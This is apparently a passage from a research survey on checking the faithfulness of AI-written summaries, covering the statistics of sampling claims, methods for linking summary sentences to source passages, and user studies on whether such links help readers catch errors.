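The chance that a random sample misses every false claim is the number of possible samples with no false claim divided by the number of all possible samples. Claude 3 Opus's summaries in *FABLES* average 23 claims. If a checker judges 12 of 23 claims at random and one of the 23 is false, the chance that it is among the 11 unchecked claims is 11/23, or 48 percent. If two are false, the chance that both are unchecked is 11/23 × 10/22, or 22 percent.

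| Claims checked, out of 23 | Chance of missing all: 1 false | 2 false | 5 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 60% | 25% |
| 12 | 48% | 22% | 1% |
| 18 | 22% | 4% | under 0.1% |

If only one of the 23 claims is false, the checker must judge 22 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If two are false and the checker judges 12, the chance of finding both is only 26 percent. Finding at least one is more likely, and is a good reason to check the rest.

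The formula assumes that checkers recognise every false claim they look at. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PhD-level specialists who checked research reports written by AI systems. The researchers hid some claims they already knew to be true or false among the rest, and four fifths of these were false. The specialists judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have missed at least 24 percent of the false ones, and perhaps nearly half. They were checking against the scientific literature, which is harder than checking a summary against one source. But *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a vendor's preprint with a similar result. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent of the same notes, though some of the difference may be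 false alarms.

If the checker recognises a false claim only three quarters of the time, the chance of missing a summary's only error with 12 checks rises from 48 to 61 percent. If the summary has two errors, the chance of missing both rises from 22 to 36 percent.

### What a clean sample is worth

Suppose the checker judges 12 claims and finds nothing wrong. If each of the model's claims has the same independent chance $p$ of being false, a clean sample of $b$ claims has probability $(1-p)^b$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

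$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/b} \approx \frac{3}{b}$$

If 12 sampled claims contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 22 percent, so a model that gets one claim in five wrong could still produce this result. The approximation gives 25 percent and is more accurate for samples above about 30. Lowering the bound to 2 percent takes about 150 claims with no errors, which is more than six summaries' worth.

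The bound for the summary itself is tighter, because the checker has already judged more than half of its claims. If three of the 23 claims were false, a sample of 12 would contain none of them 9 percent of the time. If four were false, that would happen 4 percent of the time. By the same 95 percent standard, the checker can rule out four or more false claims, but not three.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how likely a text is to be free of false claims once it has passed a partial check. Let $g$ be the probability of this before the check, and suppose a faulty text has $f$ false claims, so that it passes with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule,

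$$P(\text{no false claims} \mid \text{clean sample}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)\,q}$$

Suppose the probability $g$ that a summary has no false claims is 50 percent, and a faulty summary has two false claims. If we check 12 of a summary's 23 claims and find none false, the probability that the whole summary is faithful rises to 82 percent.

A longer summary needs more checks for the same assurance. Under the same assumptions, reaching 80 percent takes 5 checks for a text of 10 claims and 40 for a text of 80, while reaching 90 percent takes 7 and 53. A checker who always judges five claims will pass more faulty texts as they get longer and learn less from each pass. In Bańka and Chudziak's simulations, texts with two false claims passed 22 percent of the time when they had 10 claims and 88 percent of the time when they had 80. At 80 claims, a pass raised the probability from 50 to only 53 percent.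 The simulations used claims with known answers and a checker who never made a mistake, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't test it on real summaries.

The probability that a summary is entirely faithful after a clean sample depends heavily on $g$. At most five of the 130 summaries in *FABLES*, or about 4 percent, were faithful throughout. If $g$ is 4 percent and each faulty summary has two errors, checking 12 of a summary's 23 claims and finding no errors would raise the probability to only 16 percent. Newer models may well have a higher $g$, but a checker who doesn't know how much higher can't calculate a reliable probability from a clean sample.

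### The reading remains

Sampling also saves little time on a long source, because checkers spend most of their time reading. Someone who hasn't read a *FABLES* book needs 8.0 hours to check its summary, including 2.2 hours to judge the claims. Judging only half the claims saves 1.1 hours, or 14 percent. At the slower reading rate for non-fiction, the check takes 8.6 hours and the saving is the same 1.1 hours. The real saving is probably smaller, because checkers are slowest on their first few claims.

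Sampling therefore saves too little time to justify the risk of missing an error when someone has read the book to check just one summary. After 5.8 hours of reading, checking the remaining claims would take another 1.1 hours and would remove the 48 percent chance of missing a single error.

The saving is larger when one reading serves several summaries. Kim and colleagues' readers took about 11 hours to judge five summaries of a book. For someone who also had to read the book, judging half the claims would cut the total by a third, from 16.8 hours to 11.3. A checker who searches for each claim instead of reading saves time in proportion to the number of claims skipped. At five minutes each, looking up 12 claims takes an hour instead of the nearly two needed for all of them, though the checker still faces all the weaknesses of searching.

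### Choosing claims by importance or suspicion

A checker who can't judge every claim can give priority to important or doubtful ones. Huang and colleagues checked 40 claims per report. They first rated each claim's importance on a five-level scale, from claims whose removal would break the report's argument down to irrelevant material. They then used a quota for each level. In their example, 40 percent of the sample comes from the top level, 35 percent from the next and none from the bottom. Within each level, claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful were more likely to be chosen, but the others could still be included.

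Importance deserves this weight because some errors do much more harm than others. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that existing factuality scores were insensitive to errors in key information and could be similar for answers of drastically different quality. The paper is less clear about how much more a key claim should count.

A reader who knows how they will use the summary can more easily decide which claims to check. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is false, and $K$ the number of minutes the reader would lose by relying on it if it is. If all checks take equally long, the reader should start with the claim that has the highest $pK$. For example, suppose a lawyer gives the stated cause of the footbridge collapse a 2 percent chance of being wrong and the colour of the handrail a 10 percent chance. Relying on a wrong cause would waste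 600 minutes, and relying on a wrong colour would waste 10. The expected losses are 12 minutes and 1 minute, so the lawyer should check the cause first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

Checking the claims that an automatic checker flags can be far more efficient than checking a random sample, if the checker is good. The system by Bedi and colleagues uses GPT-5-mini to judge five times whether the source supports each sentence of a medical summary, then flags sentences with a low average. The researchers used sample documents to set the threshold so that, on average, no more than 15 percent of documents would have an unsupported sentence that wasn't flagged. In tests on five kinds of source, the system flagged 8 to 24 percent of sentences, including 83 to 95 percent of the unsupported ones. A random sample of the same size would have included 8 to 24 percent of the unsupported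 sentences.

Those results depend on GPT-5's judgments of which sentences were unsupported. GPT-5 comes from the same family as the model that did the flagging, so the two may miss the same errors. When the researchers simulated labeling errors that matched the flagging model's mistakes, the share of documents with an unflagged error rose to as much as 27 percent. The results against clinicians' own labels are more reassuring. The system flagged 73 of the 83 sentences that two clinicians had marked as unsupported in 46 documents, counting each clinician's marks separately. The 15 percent limit is also an average over similar documents, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular summary. Flags also help only if someone acts on them, and in the researchers' small trial, clinicians edited flagged and unflagged errors at similar rates.

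*PremiseCheck* (2026) reports much weaker results on comments in peer reviews of scientific papers. A factual error appeared in 4.8 percent of the comments. Among the 5 percent ranked most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection, so at least about six in seven of those comments were still correct. Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper found an error for 40 percent of the papers whose reviews contained one. A reviewer's misreading of a paper may be harder to detect than an unsupported sentence in a medical note, and three comments per paper is a small number to check. Even so, a reader shouldn't assume that unflagged claims are correct.

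For a single summary, it makes sense to check the most important claims first, then those a program flags as doubtful, and to spend any remaining time on a few others chosen at random. Only the random checks can catch an error that looks both minor and plausible.

### Correcting for a biased choice

Choosing suspicious claims makes the sample a poor guide to the error rate. Suppose a program flags 20 of 100 claims as suspicious. A checker judges all 20 and finds 8 false, then judges a random 20 of the other 80 and finds 1 false. Nine of the 40 checked claims are false, or 22.5 percent, but that overstates the error rate because flagged claims make up half the sample and only a fifth of all the claims.

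The standard correction is inverse probability weighting, which counts each error in proportion to how unlikely the claim was to be chosen:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of checked claims, $e_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is false and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the claim's probability of being chosen. The flagged claims were certain to be chosen, so their 8 errors count once each. The others had a one in four chance, so the single error among them counts four times. The estimate is 12 false claims in 100. If the checker had judged only flagged claims, no weighting could have recovered the error rate among the rest.

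Several recent papers develop methods of this kind for choosing which items people should label. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, combine the weights with a model's predictions for every item. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that concentrating on items the model is uncertain about makes estimates more precise only if the model is also more likely to be wrong about those items. Otherwise, the estimates can become very noisy. In the example, an unflagged claim with a one in forty chance of being chosen would add 40 errors to the estimate if it were chosen and turned out to be false.

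Deciding when to stop can also cause bias, because a checker who stops as soon as the results look good enough will tend to stop after a lucky run. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their guarantee in such cases, and develops intervals that remain valid whenever the checker stops. These corrections help people estimate rates over many texts, but they can't be used to identify which unchecked claims in a single summary are false.

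### Summaries with few errors

Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that sampling might not help much with summaries that have very few errors, but they didn't think this mattered in practice because the models of the time made plenty. That argument was fair in 2023 but is much weaker now. Mixtral's summaries in *FABLES* averaged nearly nine faulty claims, so a checker who judged half the claims in a typical one would almost certainly find an error. Claude 3 Opus's summaries averaged only about two faulty claims, or about 0.5 by the stricter count, so the same check would be more likely to miss them.

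Bedi and colleagues' figures fall in the same range. GPT-5 labeled 4.4 to 8.5 percent of the sentences in Llama 3.3 70B's medical summaries as unsupported. That is about three sentences per summary in the longest summaries, which averaged 36 sentences, and roughly one or fewer in the others. Liu and colleagues found eight errors in the five abstracts by 2026 models that they checked. When a summary has one or two errors, a check of half its claims often misses them all by chance.

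Low error rates also make models harder to rank. If errors are independent, a study needs about 200 claims from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10 and 20 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. For rates of 2 and 4 percent, it needs about 1,100 claims from each model, or summaries of about 50 books at 23 claims per summary. Researchers who judged only half the claims in each summary would need about 100 books to reach the same number of claims, so they would save no judging time and add about 290 hours of reading.

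## How summary sentences are linked to passages in the source

Source attribution is meant to reduce how much of the source a checker has to read, because judging fewer claims saves little time if the checker still has to read the whole document. Each sentence of the summary is linked to the passages said to support it, so the checker can start there instead of at the beginning.

Rashkin and colleagues call a sentence attributable only if it passes their "according to" test against the linked passages, not the source as a whole.

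Attribution is a stricter test than faithfulness because the linked passage itself must support the sentence. If page 152 of the footbridge report supports a sentence but the link leads to page 61, which doesn't, the sentence is faithful to the report but not attributable to the linked page.

### Measuring the quality of a link

Researchers usually measure citation precision and full support. Citation precision is the share of linked passages that support at least part of the sentence they are linked to. Full support, which some papers call citation recall, is the share of sentences whose linked passages together support everything in them. Suppose the footbridge summary says, "The council's engineer inspected the bridge in March and recommended closing it." If the only linked passage reports the engineer's March inspection but not the recommendation, the passage counts toward citation precision,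 but the sentence is not fully supported.

| Linked passages | Precision | Everything supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Page 61 (the inspection) | 1 of 1 | No |
| Page 61 and page 12 (a list of the council's bridges) | 1 of 2 | No |
| Page 61 and page 152 (the recommendation) | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| The whole report | 1 of 1 | Yes |

The last row gets perfect marks and is useless, so studies also report how long the linked passages are.

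A summary sentence may not be fully supported by the passages it cites because the sentence is wrong or because its citation is wrong or missing. In *WebCiteS*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) separate these cases by checking each sentence twice, once against the passages it cites and once against everything the model was given. A faithful sentence with no citation scores 0 on the first check and 1 on the second. A bad link therefore gives the reader a reason to check the rest of the source, but doesn't show that the sentence is false.

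### Citing while writing

A model can add the links as it writes the summary. Software first cuts the source into units, such as sentences, and labels them. The model writes a sentence and adds the labels of the units that support it. Software then turns the labels into locations that a reader can open. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends this method because formatting errors tend to increase when the model has to handle locations too early. OpenAI also tells developers to validate the citations before showing them to users.

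Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar feature built into Claude. The feature splits plain text and PDFs into sentences and returns each cited passage with its position or page number. According to Anthropic, the model can cite several sentences together but not part of a sentence. Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM* explains that citations in NotebookLM, its tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, are direct quotations that a reader can select to see in context. Each source can be up to 500,000 words long, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, so a 200-page report fits easily.

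Claude can't cite images or scanned pages that have no extractable text, so a finding that appears only in a chart will have no link. Claude can also leave a statement uncited, so in its instructions for extracting data, Anthropic tells developers to check that every field has at least one citation.

The model can also cite the wrong passage. The quoted text doesn't count towards the model's output, which suggests that software copies it from the source, so the quotation should be accurate. But the quoted passage may not support the claim, and Anthropic's documentation doesn't report how often cited passages do.

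In *WebCiteS*, a study of Chinese summaries of web search results, about 20 percent of the best model's sentences were not fully supported by their citations. The figure is approximate because an entailment model did the checking, and it matched human citations only 82.3 percent of the time. The models did worse with full web pages, about 4,000 characters in total, than with snippets totalling about 1,000, and worse again when the researchers cut the pages into smaller units. Both results suggest that linking to single sentences in a long report would be difficult, though the models tested are now old.

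### Searching for support afterwards

A separate program can add links to a finished summary, whoever wrote it. The program splits the summary and the source into sentences, scores every source sentence against each summary sentence, and links the best matches. Some source sentence always scores highest, so the program can add a link even when nothing in the source supports the claim. Requiring a minimum score removes some of these bad links, but it also leaves some faithful sentences with no link.

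Krishna and colleagues compared eight such programs on 125 units from human-written summaries of science fiction stories. They hand-marked the story sentences that best supported each unit, then counted how often each program ranked the right sentence near the top. The table shows four of the eight programs.

| Program | How it finds matches | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPAL | Trained to match summaries with sources | 61% | 68% | 77% |
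| MultiVers | Trained to verify facts | 47% | 58% | 71% |
| BM25 | Shared keywords | 38% | 46% | 56% |
| SummaC-NLI | Entailment | 22% | 26% | 34% |

The best program left the right sentence out of its top three for 39 percent of the units and out of its top ten for nearly a quarter. The stories averaged only about 5,200 words, and a book or a long report has many more sentences that could look like a match. The programs date from 2022 or earlier, so current ones may do much better, but a brief search found no accuracy figures from 2025 or 2026 for links into a single long source.

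B, Conroy and colleagues (2025), in *Where did you get that?*, studied links for analysts, who can't report anything without knowing its source. They did the work in 2023. They first compared two ways of linking sentences from human-written news summaries to the original articles. One used an entailment model, and the other used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers so a program can find the source sentences closest in meaning. Three analysts judged the links for 30 sentences.

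The analysts preferred the links found with embeddings. They also found more support when the program offered three sentences from anywhere in the articles than when it offered one sentence with its neighbours. Entailment did badly here, as in Krishna and colleagues' test, probably because an abstractive sentence often combines several source sentences, none of which entails it alone.

However, analysts judged that embeddings' links contradicted the summary more often than the entailment model's did. With one linked sentence, this happened in 10 percent of cases for embeddings and none for the entailment model. With three, the figures were 10 and 7 percent. Two sentences can be close in meaning and still disagree about a date or a name.

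### Writing from selected passages

The third approach is to choose the passages before writing the summary. B and colleagues tried a simple version, in which a program called occams copied important sentences from the source and GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased them as a readable paragraph. For comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo also summarised the source without preselected sentences. The researchers then used embeddings to link each sentence in both kinds of summary to three source sentences.

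Annotators found full support more often for the paraphrased extracts on all three kinds of source. The linked sentences fully supported at least 74 percent of the sentences in these extracts for news and for reports on cyber attacks, and 58.9 percent for a mixture of tweets, Reddit posts and news about disasters. The table shows how often annotators thought a linked sentence contradicted the summary.

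| Source and judges | Paraphrased extract | Free summary |
|---|---|---|
| News, analysts | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Cyber reports, analysts | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| Cyber reports, security experts | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Disaster posts and news, analysts | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Each percentage is based on 90 judgements, so the largest gap is only seven judgements. The annotators also disagreed about what counts as a contradiction. Of the three analysts who judged the cyber reports, one marked 16 contradictions and another marked none. The news test also favoured the paraphrased extracts, because the program only had to search the extract, which was typically about five sentences long, and it showed the analysts three of those sentences.

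Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) extended the approach in *Attribute First, then Generate*. Their model marks relevant phrases in the source, groups them into sets that fit in one sentence, and writes each sentence from its set, which then serves as the citation. On news summaries, the cited text averaged 93 tokens per sentence, compared with 844 when the model cited whole articles as it wrote. But the share of sentences that an automatic checker classified as supported fell from 88.7 to 79.5 percent. A whole article is more likely than a few phrases to contain the support, so precise links tend to score lower on this measure even when they are more useful.

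### An example of selecting first

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, presents a newer system that summarises several news articles on one topic, using Claude Opus 4.8. It works in five steps:

1. The model splits each article into short claims and copies a supporting quotation for each. Software finds the quotation in the article and records its position.
2. The system groups claims from different articles that mean the same thing, and flags claims that contradict each other.
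3. A ranking program selects claims that are salient, match their quotations and don't repeat one another.
4. The model rewrites the selected claims as prose and ends each sentence with the labels of the claims it used.
5. An entailment model checks each sentence against its quotations.

The check in step 5 tests whether the quotations support the sentence as a whole, then splits the sentence into separate facts and tests each one. Suppose a quotation says that an engineer examined the footbridge on 14 March, and the model writes, "An engineer inspected the bridge in March and found no defects." The first test might pass this sentence because so much of it matches the quotation, but the second would find no support for "found no defects." The system then looks for a better quotation or rewrites the sentence, and drops the sentence if two repairs fail.

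Guan compared this system with three others: one that cited passages while writing, Slobodkin and colleagues' method, and a version of Guan's own system that added links after writing.

| | Citing while writing | Slobodkin and colleagues | Guan, links added afterwards | Guan, selecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 59 | 76 | 79 | 84 |
| Citation recall | 70 | 78 | 78 | 81 |
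| Tokens cited per claim | 95 | 34 | 24 | 22 |
| Claims fully supported, according to people | 68% | 82% | not tested | 89% |

An automatic checker produced the precision and recall scores. Three graduate students who saw only the cited text ranked the systems in the same order. The system that cited while writing scored low even though it used the same 2026 model.

Precision fell only from 84 to 79 when Guan's system added links after writing the summary instead of selecting source passages first. The main difference was that 11 percent of sentences then had no link, because the search found no good enough match. When the system selects passages first, every remaining sentence links to real text.

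That guarantee doesn't cover the meaning of the text. In Guan's tests, 10 percent of the extracted claims weren't supported by their quotations, though filtering reduced this to 6 percent. In 12 percent of claims, the model made a mistake when restoring context, such as a person, time or place. Software matched 4 percent of quotations to the wrong occurrence of the same words. The extracted claims also covered only 81 percent of the salient facts, so the rest were lost before the model began writing the summary.

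### What carries over to a single long source

Guan's articles came to only about 1,200 words per topic, so these results provide little evidence about a 200-page report. Storing quotations and testing each fact separately should work the same way for a source of any length. The system already cuts long documents into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens.

Grouping claims could also be useful within one source. If the footbridge report gives corroded bolts as the cause on page 48 and a cracked beam on page 163, the system might flag the contradiction. But on a sample of news articles, the entailment model detected only 65 percent of contradictions, and it wouldn't show that the later finding replaces the earlier one.

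Other steps would be harder with a long report. The articles averaged 430 words and yielded 21 claims each, so at the same rate an 80,000-word report would yield about 3,900, from which the system would have to choose perhaps 20. The system ranks claims partly by how many articles repeat them. That signal doesn't exist for a single report, and a recommendation that appears once, on page 152, might rank low. A 512-token chunk may also leave out context needed to interpret a claim correctly. Guan acknowledges that the tests cover only English news.

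### Genuine passages beside unsupported claims

A link can lead to a real passage on the right subject that doesn't support the summary sentence. B and colleagues found several such cases. One source called it "likely" that attackers would compromise a network, but the summary called it "highly likely". Another summary described one of four alleged masterminds of an attack as "the" mastermind. A third said that a woman had known an alleged gunman for almost ten years, but according to the source she had been married to him for that long. In each case, a reader who followed the link would have found the right person or event, and would have had to notice a difference of a word or two to catch the error.

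Guan gives an example in which the linked passages don't support part of a summary sentence. The model that cited while writing summarized several articles about a drug recall and linked its summary to three paragraphs of one article. The summary also included advice that patients consult their doctors, which came from a different article. It repeated the company's claim that the impurity came from a solvent supplier but left out that investigators had traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. Readers could not tell from the link that this finding was missing.

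Conversely, a correct sentence is sometimes linked to a passage that appears to refute it. Many of the contradictions that B and colleagues examined arose because the linked sentence described an earlier or later time, when the facts were different. A reader who trusted the link would have rejected a true claim. Experiments with links have tested whether readers notice such problems.

### Why a sentence about forty pages resists linking

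Suppose pages 80 to 119 of the footbridge report cover the letters between the council and its engineer. The summary reduces them to one sentence: "The council put off repairs every time its engineer asked for them." In the letters, the engineer asked six times and the council replied each time that it would wait, but the inquiry never draws that conclusion itself.

To support this sentence, a link needs twelve passages: all six requests and all six replies. A program that offers only the three closest matches can't supply them. Even all twelve wouldn't be enough, because they can't rule out a seventh request that the council granted. Citation precision would be perfect, since every passage supports part of the sentence, but "every time" would still lack support. A link to all forty pages would let a reader check the claim, but they would have to read about 16,000 words, which takes more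 than an hour.

Evidence from shorter sources suggests that scattered support is hard to collect. In tests averaging about three short articles per topic, Guan's system found 64 percent of the supporting articles for facts that two or more articles supported, and Slobodkin and colleagues' system found 38 percent. Guan also cites a 2026 paper by Hexuan Wang and colleagues, *Are finer citations always better?*, which reports that requiring a model to cite single sentences made its citations worse. They attribute this to small units separating pieces of text that are needed together to support a statement.

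Selecting passages first would avoid the problem mainly by changing the summary. A model that had to write from two of the letters could say that the council put off repairs in March and again in June. A reader can check that in a minute, but it leaves out the pattern that the forty pages are about. B and colleagues quote a study by Worledge and colleagues that found the same trade-off across outputs ranging from search results to freely written answers. People found the freer text more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half.

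## Whether source links help people catch errors

A link to the right passage is useful only if it helps readers reach a correct verdict or reach it sooner. Krishna and colleagues tested this in their experiment with planted errors. Annotators judged 50 altered and 50 unaltered units from summaries of science fiction stories. Some saw the story without highlights, and others saw up to five sentences highlighted by SuperPAL, the best of the linking programs the researchers had compared. A third group saw sentences the researchers had marked by hand, which are probably about as good as links can get. No annotator judged the same summary under more than one condition.

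| Highlights | Correct verdicts | Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) | Median time per unit | Median time, first five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Marked by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Neither kind of highlight made the verdicts more accurate. Annotators without highlights got only 7 percent of the units wrong, so there was little room for improvement. But even the hand-marked sentences didn't reduce mistakes, which suggests that annotators who made mistakes had usually found the right part of the story but misjudged it, and a link can't prevent that kind of error.

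Highlights should have been well suited to exposing the planted errors. Each altered unit began as a true statement about the story, so the story contained a relevant passage to highlight, and that passage would normally contradict the altered version. A claim a model invents may have no such passage.

The accuracy figures combine altered and unaltered units, so we can't tell whether highlights changed the kind of mistakes people made. With highlights, annotators could have rejected fewer true units but accepted more false ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged.

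Highlights saved time on the first few units. If the medians are typical, judging five units took nearly ten minutes without highlights, seven with SuperPAL's and five with the hand-marked ones. After that, annotators knew the story and needed less help. SuperPAL's highlights raised the median time over all units, perhaps because annotators had to read and dismiss the wrong ones. So links may help someone who checks a few claims more than someone who checks them all, provided the quick early judgments were as accurate as the later ones.

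### Why annotators still read the whole source

Krishna and colleagues also questioned five annotators who had used SuperPAL's highlights to judge mostly model-written summaries of stories and biomedical articles. Four said the highlights were sometimes useful, and the fifth said they were useful. Three said the highlights would not have been enough without reading the source, and two said they would sometimes have been enough for the stories.

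One reason was that even a relevant highlight sometimes left out information, such as a character's name. Another was that similar things from different parts of the source could get mixed up in the highlights and the summary, especially with pronouns. This also happened with biomedical articles that discussed other researchers' work. In the footbridge report, a highlighted sentence such as "He advised closing it at once" might refer to a different engineer and a different bridge, and a reader would need to have read the surrounding pages to know.

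The highlights were also least helpful for bad summaries. One annotator said the highlights for these "were often a mess", and that even correct parts needed careful checking. For better summaries, the same annotator, who had already read the source, could often remember that a claim was correct and used the highlight to find the passage or refresh their memory of a detail.

Annotators found highlights more useful when the summary nearly copied the source. But they had more trouble with biomedical articles, even though those summaries copied far more wording than the story summaries did. Numbers, abbreviations and symbols may have been the problem. One annotator often searched for numbers from the biomedical summaries and found that the article rarely supported them, or that the summary had an equals sign instead of a greater-than sign.

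The researchers concluded that annotators should read the entire source rather than rely on highlights alone, because highlights could bias their judgement. This is reasonable advice for a story of about 5,200 words, but for someone checking a summary of a 200-page report, it removes most of the reason for having links.

### Quicker verdicts and more wrong answers accepted

The clearest evidence of such a bias comes from answers to questions, not summaries. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had models highlight the key facts in a question and the places in their answer that used those facts. They then asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions were correct. Half of the 120 answers were wrong. Each student judged ten, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes for each. The answers were the same in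 both groups except for the highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |

Students with highlights took 24 percent less time, but they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, compared with just over a quarter for the other group.

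A likely explanation is that highlights can be accurate even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a question says that a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, and the answer adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them. The highlights correctly link both numbers to the question, but nothing marks the addition as a mistake. A linked summary can mislead in the same way, as in the deposition example, where the cited passage mentioned the $10 million but not life insurance.

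Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are right more often than they are wrong. The argument depends on the share of wrong answers, $w$. Highlights raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points on right answers and lowered it by 17.38 points on wrong ones, so they improve overall accuracy when

$$5.66\,(1 - w) > 17.38\,w$$

Highlights improve overall accuracy if fewer than about 25 percent of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers people catch. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, people judging at the students' rates without highlights would accept 14 wrong answers and reject 201 right ones, a total of 215 mistakes. With highlights, they would make 170 mistakes, rejecting 147 right answers but accepting 23 wrong ones.

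The benefit is also less certain than the harm. The students' results had standard deviations of 20 to 30 points. If those figures measure differences between students, and the two groups were about the same size, the gain on right answers could easily be due to chance, while the loss on wrong answers probably isn't. The time limit may have increased the harm, because someone in a hurry has more reason to take a highlight as a sign that the answer is right.

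Highlights can also reduce accuracy if they mark the wrong text. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights reduced the time and effort people needed to classify texts, but poor highlights made people less accurate.

### Trust in an answer that is half wrong

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), 104 employees of a technology company rated different ways of showing the same answer to a question about which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom. Participants were to assume that the source, a Wikipedia paragraph, was accurate. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. For example, it dated *The Fighting Temptations* to 2002, but the paragraph says 2003.

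Participants first saw the answer without links. They later saw it with reference numbers that linked to sentences in the paragraph, and with the relevant parts of the paragraph highlighted. They rated each version from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in the system | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlighted source | 3.23 | 3.81 |

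Participants trusted the system more when it showed its sources, even though the answer was equally wrong with or without them. They also found it harder to judge the answer's accuracy, and some said the markings overwhelmed or distracted them. They still preferred both linked versions to the plain one, so readers' preference for links is weak evidence that links help them catch errors.

This doesn't show that the links fooled anyone. Even the highest trust rating was below the middle of the scale, and 87 of the 104 participants had rated the plain answer's accuracy 4 or less. Someone who had noticed the errors might reasonably trust a system more if it made them easy to trace. The order of the versions could also have affected the ratings, because everyone saw the links last, after six other designs that scored each part of the answer for accuracy.

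Those scores had a more useful effect. The 17 participants who had rated the plain answer as fairly accurate tended to trust the system less after seeing the scores, while the others tended to trust it more. The scores pointed to the doubtful words, whereas a reader with only a link has to compare the answer with the source to find the error. But the researchers had assigned the scores by hand, and a program that scores real summaries will make mistakes.

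Do and colleagues recommend reference numbers or highlights to increase trust. They also suggest letting users turn them off, or leaving them out if ease of checking matters more than trust. Ease of checking matters more to someone checking a summary, because it is hard to count more trust as a benefit when the system has just given a half-wrong answer.

### Studies that found a benefit

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Its program, BLIP, looks for a small set of sentences that gets the same answer from a model as the whole document did. It then drops sentences from the set until removing any of those left would change the answer.

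Eight people considered answers to questions about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial document. Some answers came with passages found by BLIP, some with passages from a similarity search, and some with none. On average, people rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness in supporting the answer, compared with 3.1 for the search passages. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82 percent of the time.

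Participants who had no source passage, or a poor one, often used keyword searches instead. They typically tried about two searches and skimmed more than 18 matches to find the relevant text. A good passage could save them some of that work. But the study had only eight participants, and it doesn't report how long they took or whether their verdicts were right.

A high rating for usefulness in supporting an answer is also weak evidence of usefulness in catching a wrong one. A model that misreads a sentence may misread it again when BLIP tests that sentence alone, and the sentence will then pass. Lin and colleagues recognise that passages behind both right and wrong answers pass this test, and that only a person can tell them apart.

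The BLIP study estimates that a person using BLIP would have to review only 3 to 12 percent of a document. That figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that someone with a passage that reproduces the answer needs to read nothing else. Krishna and colleagues' annotators mostly disagreed with that assumption, at least for summaries. Even in the BLIP study, one passage named an officer under "use of force details" without making clear whether he had used force.

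In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed 31 annotators checking whether the quotations cited for a sentence supported everything in it. The sentences came from answers to 480 questions, including web searches and requests for medical advice. Some answers were mostly direct quotations, and others paraphrased, condensed or added to them. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers compared each person's times with that person's average for the quoted answers.

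Paraphrasing the quotations increased the checking time by more than 40 percent. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote without sources, and that a program later linked to web pages, took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. The first comparison is a better test of wording, because both kinds of answer used the same quotations and had a similar number of citations per sentence (1.19 and 1.33). The sentences written without sources averaged 3.14 citations each, and those citations fully supported only 43 percent of the sentences, so annotators had more to read and were less likely to find the support they needed.

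The time it takes to check a sentence doesn't depend only on the number of citations. Google's Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence, yet its sentences took longer to check than the quoted, paraphrased or condensed ones. In August and September 2024, its citations fully supported only 15 percent of its sentences.

This study shows which linked sentences are quickest to check, but every annotator had links, so it can't show whether links help. It measured how long annotators took to reach a verdict, not how many verdicts were correct. The results are still discouraging for summaries, because abstractive sentences are slow to check even with the evidence beside them.

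### When everyone has links

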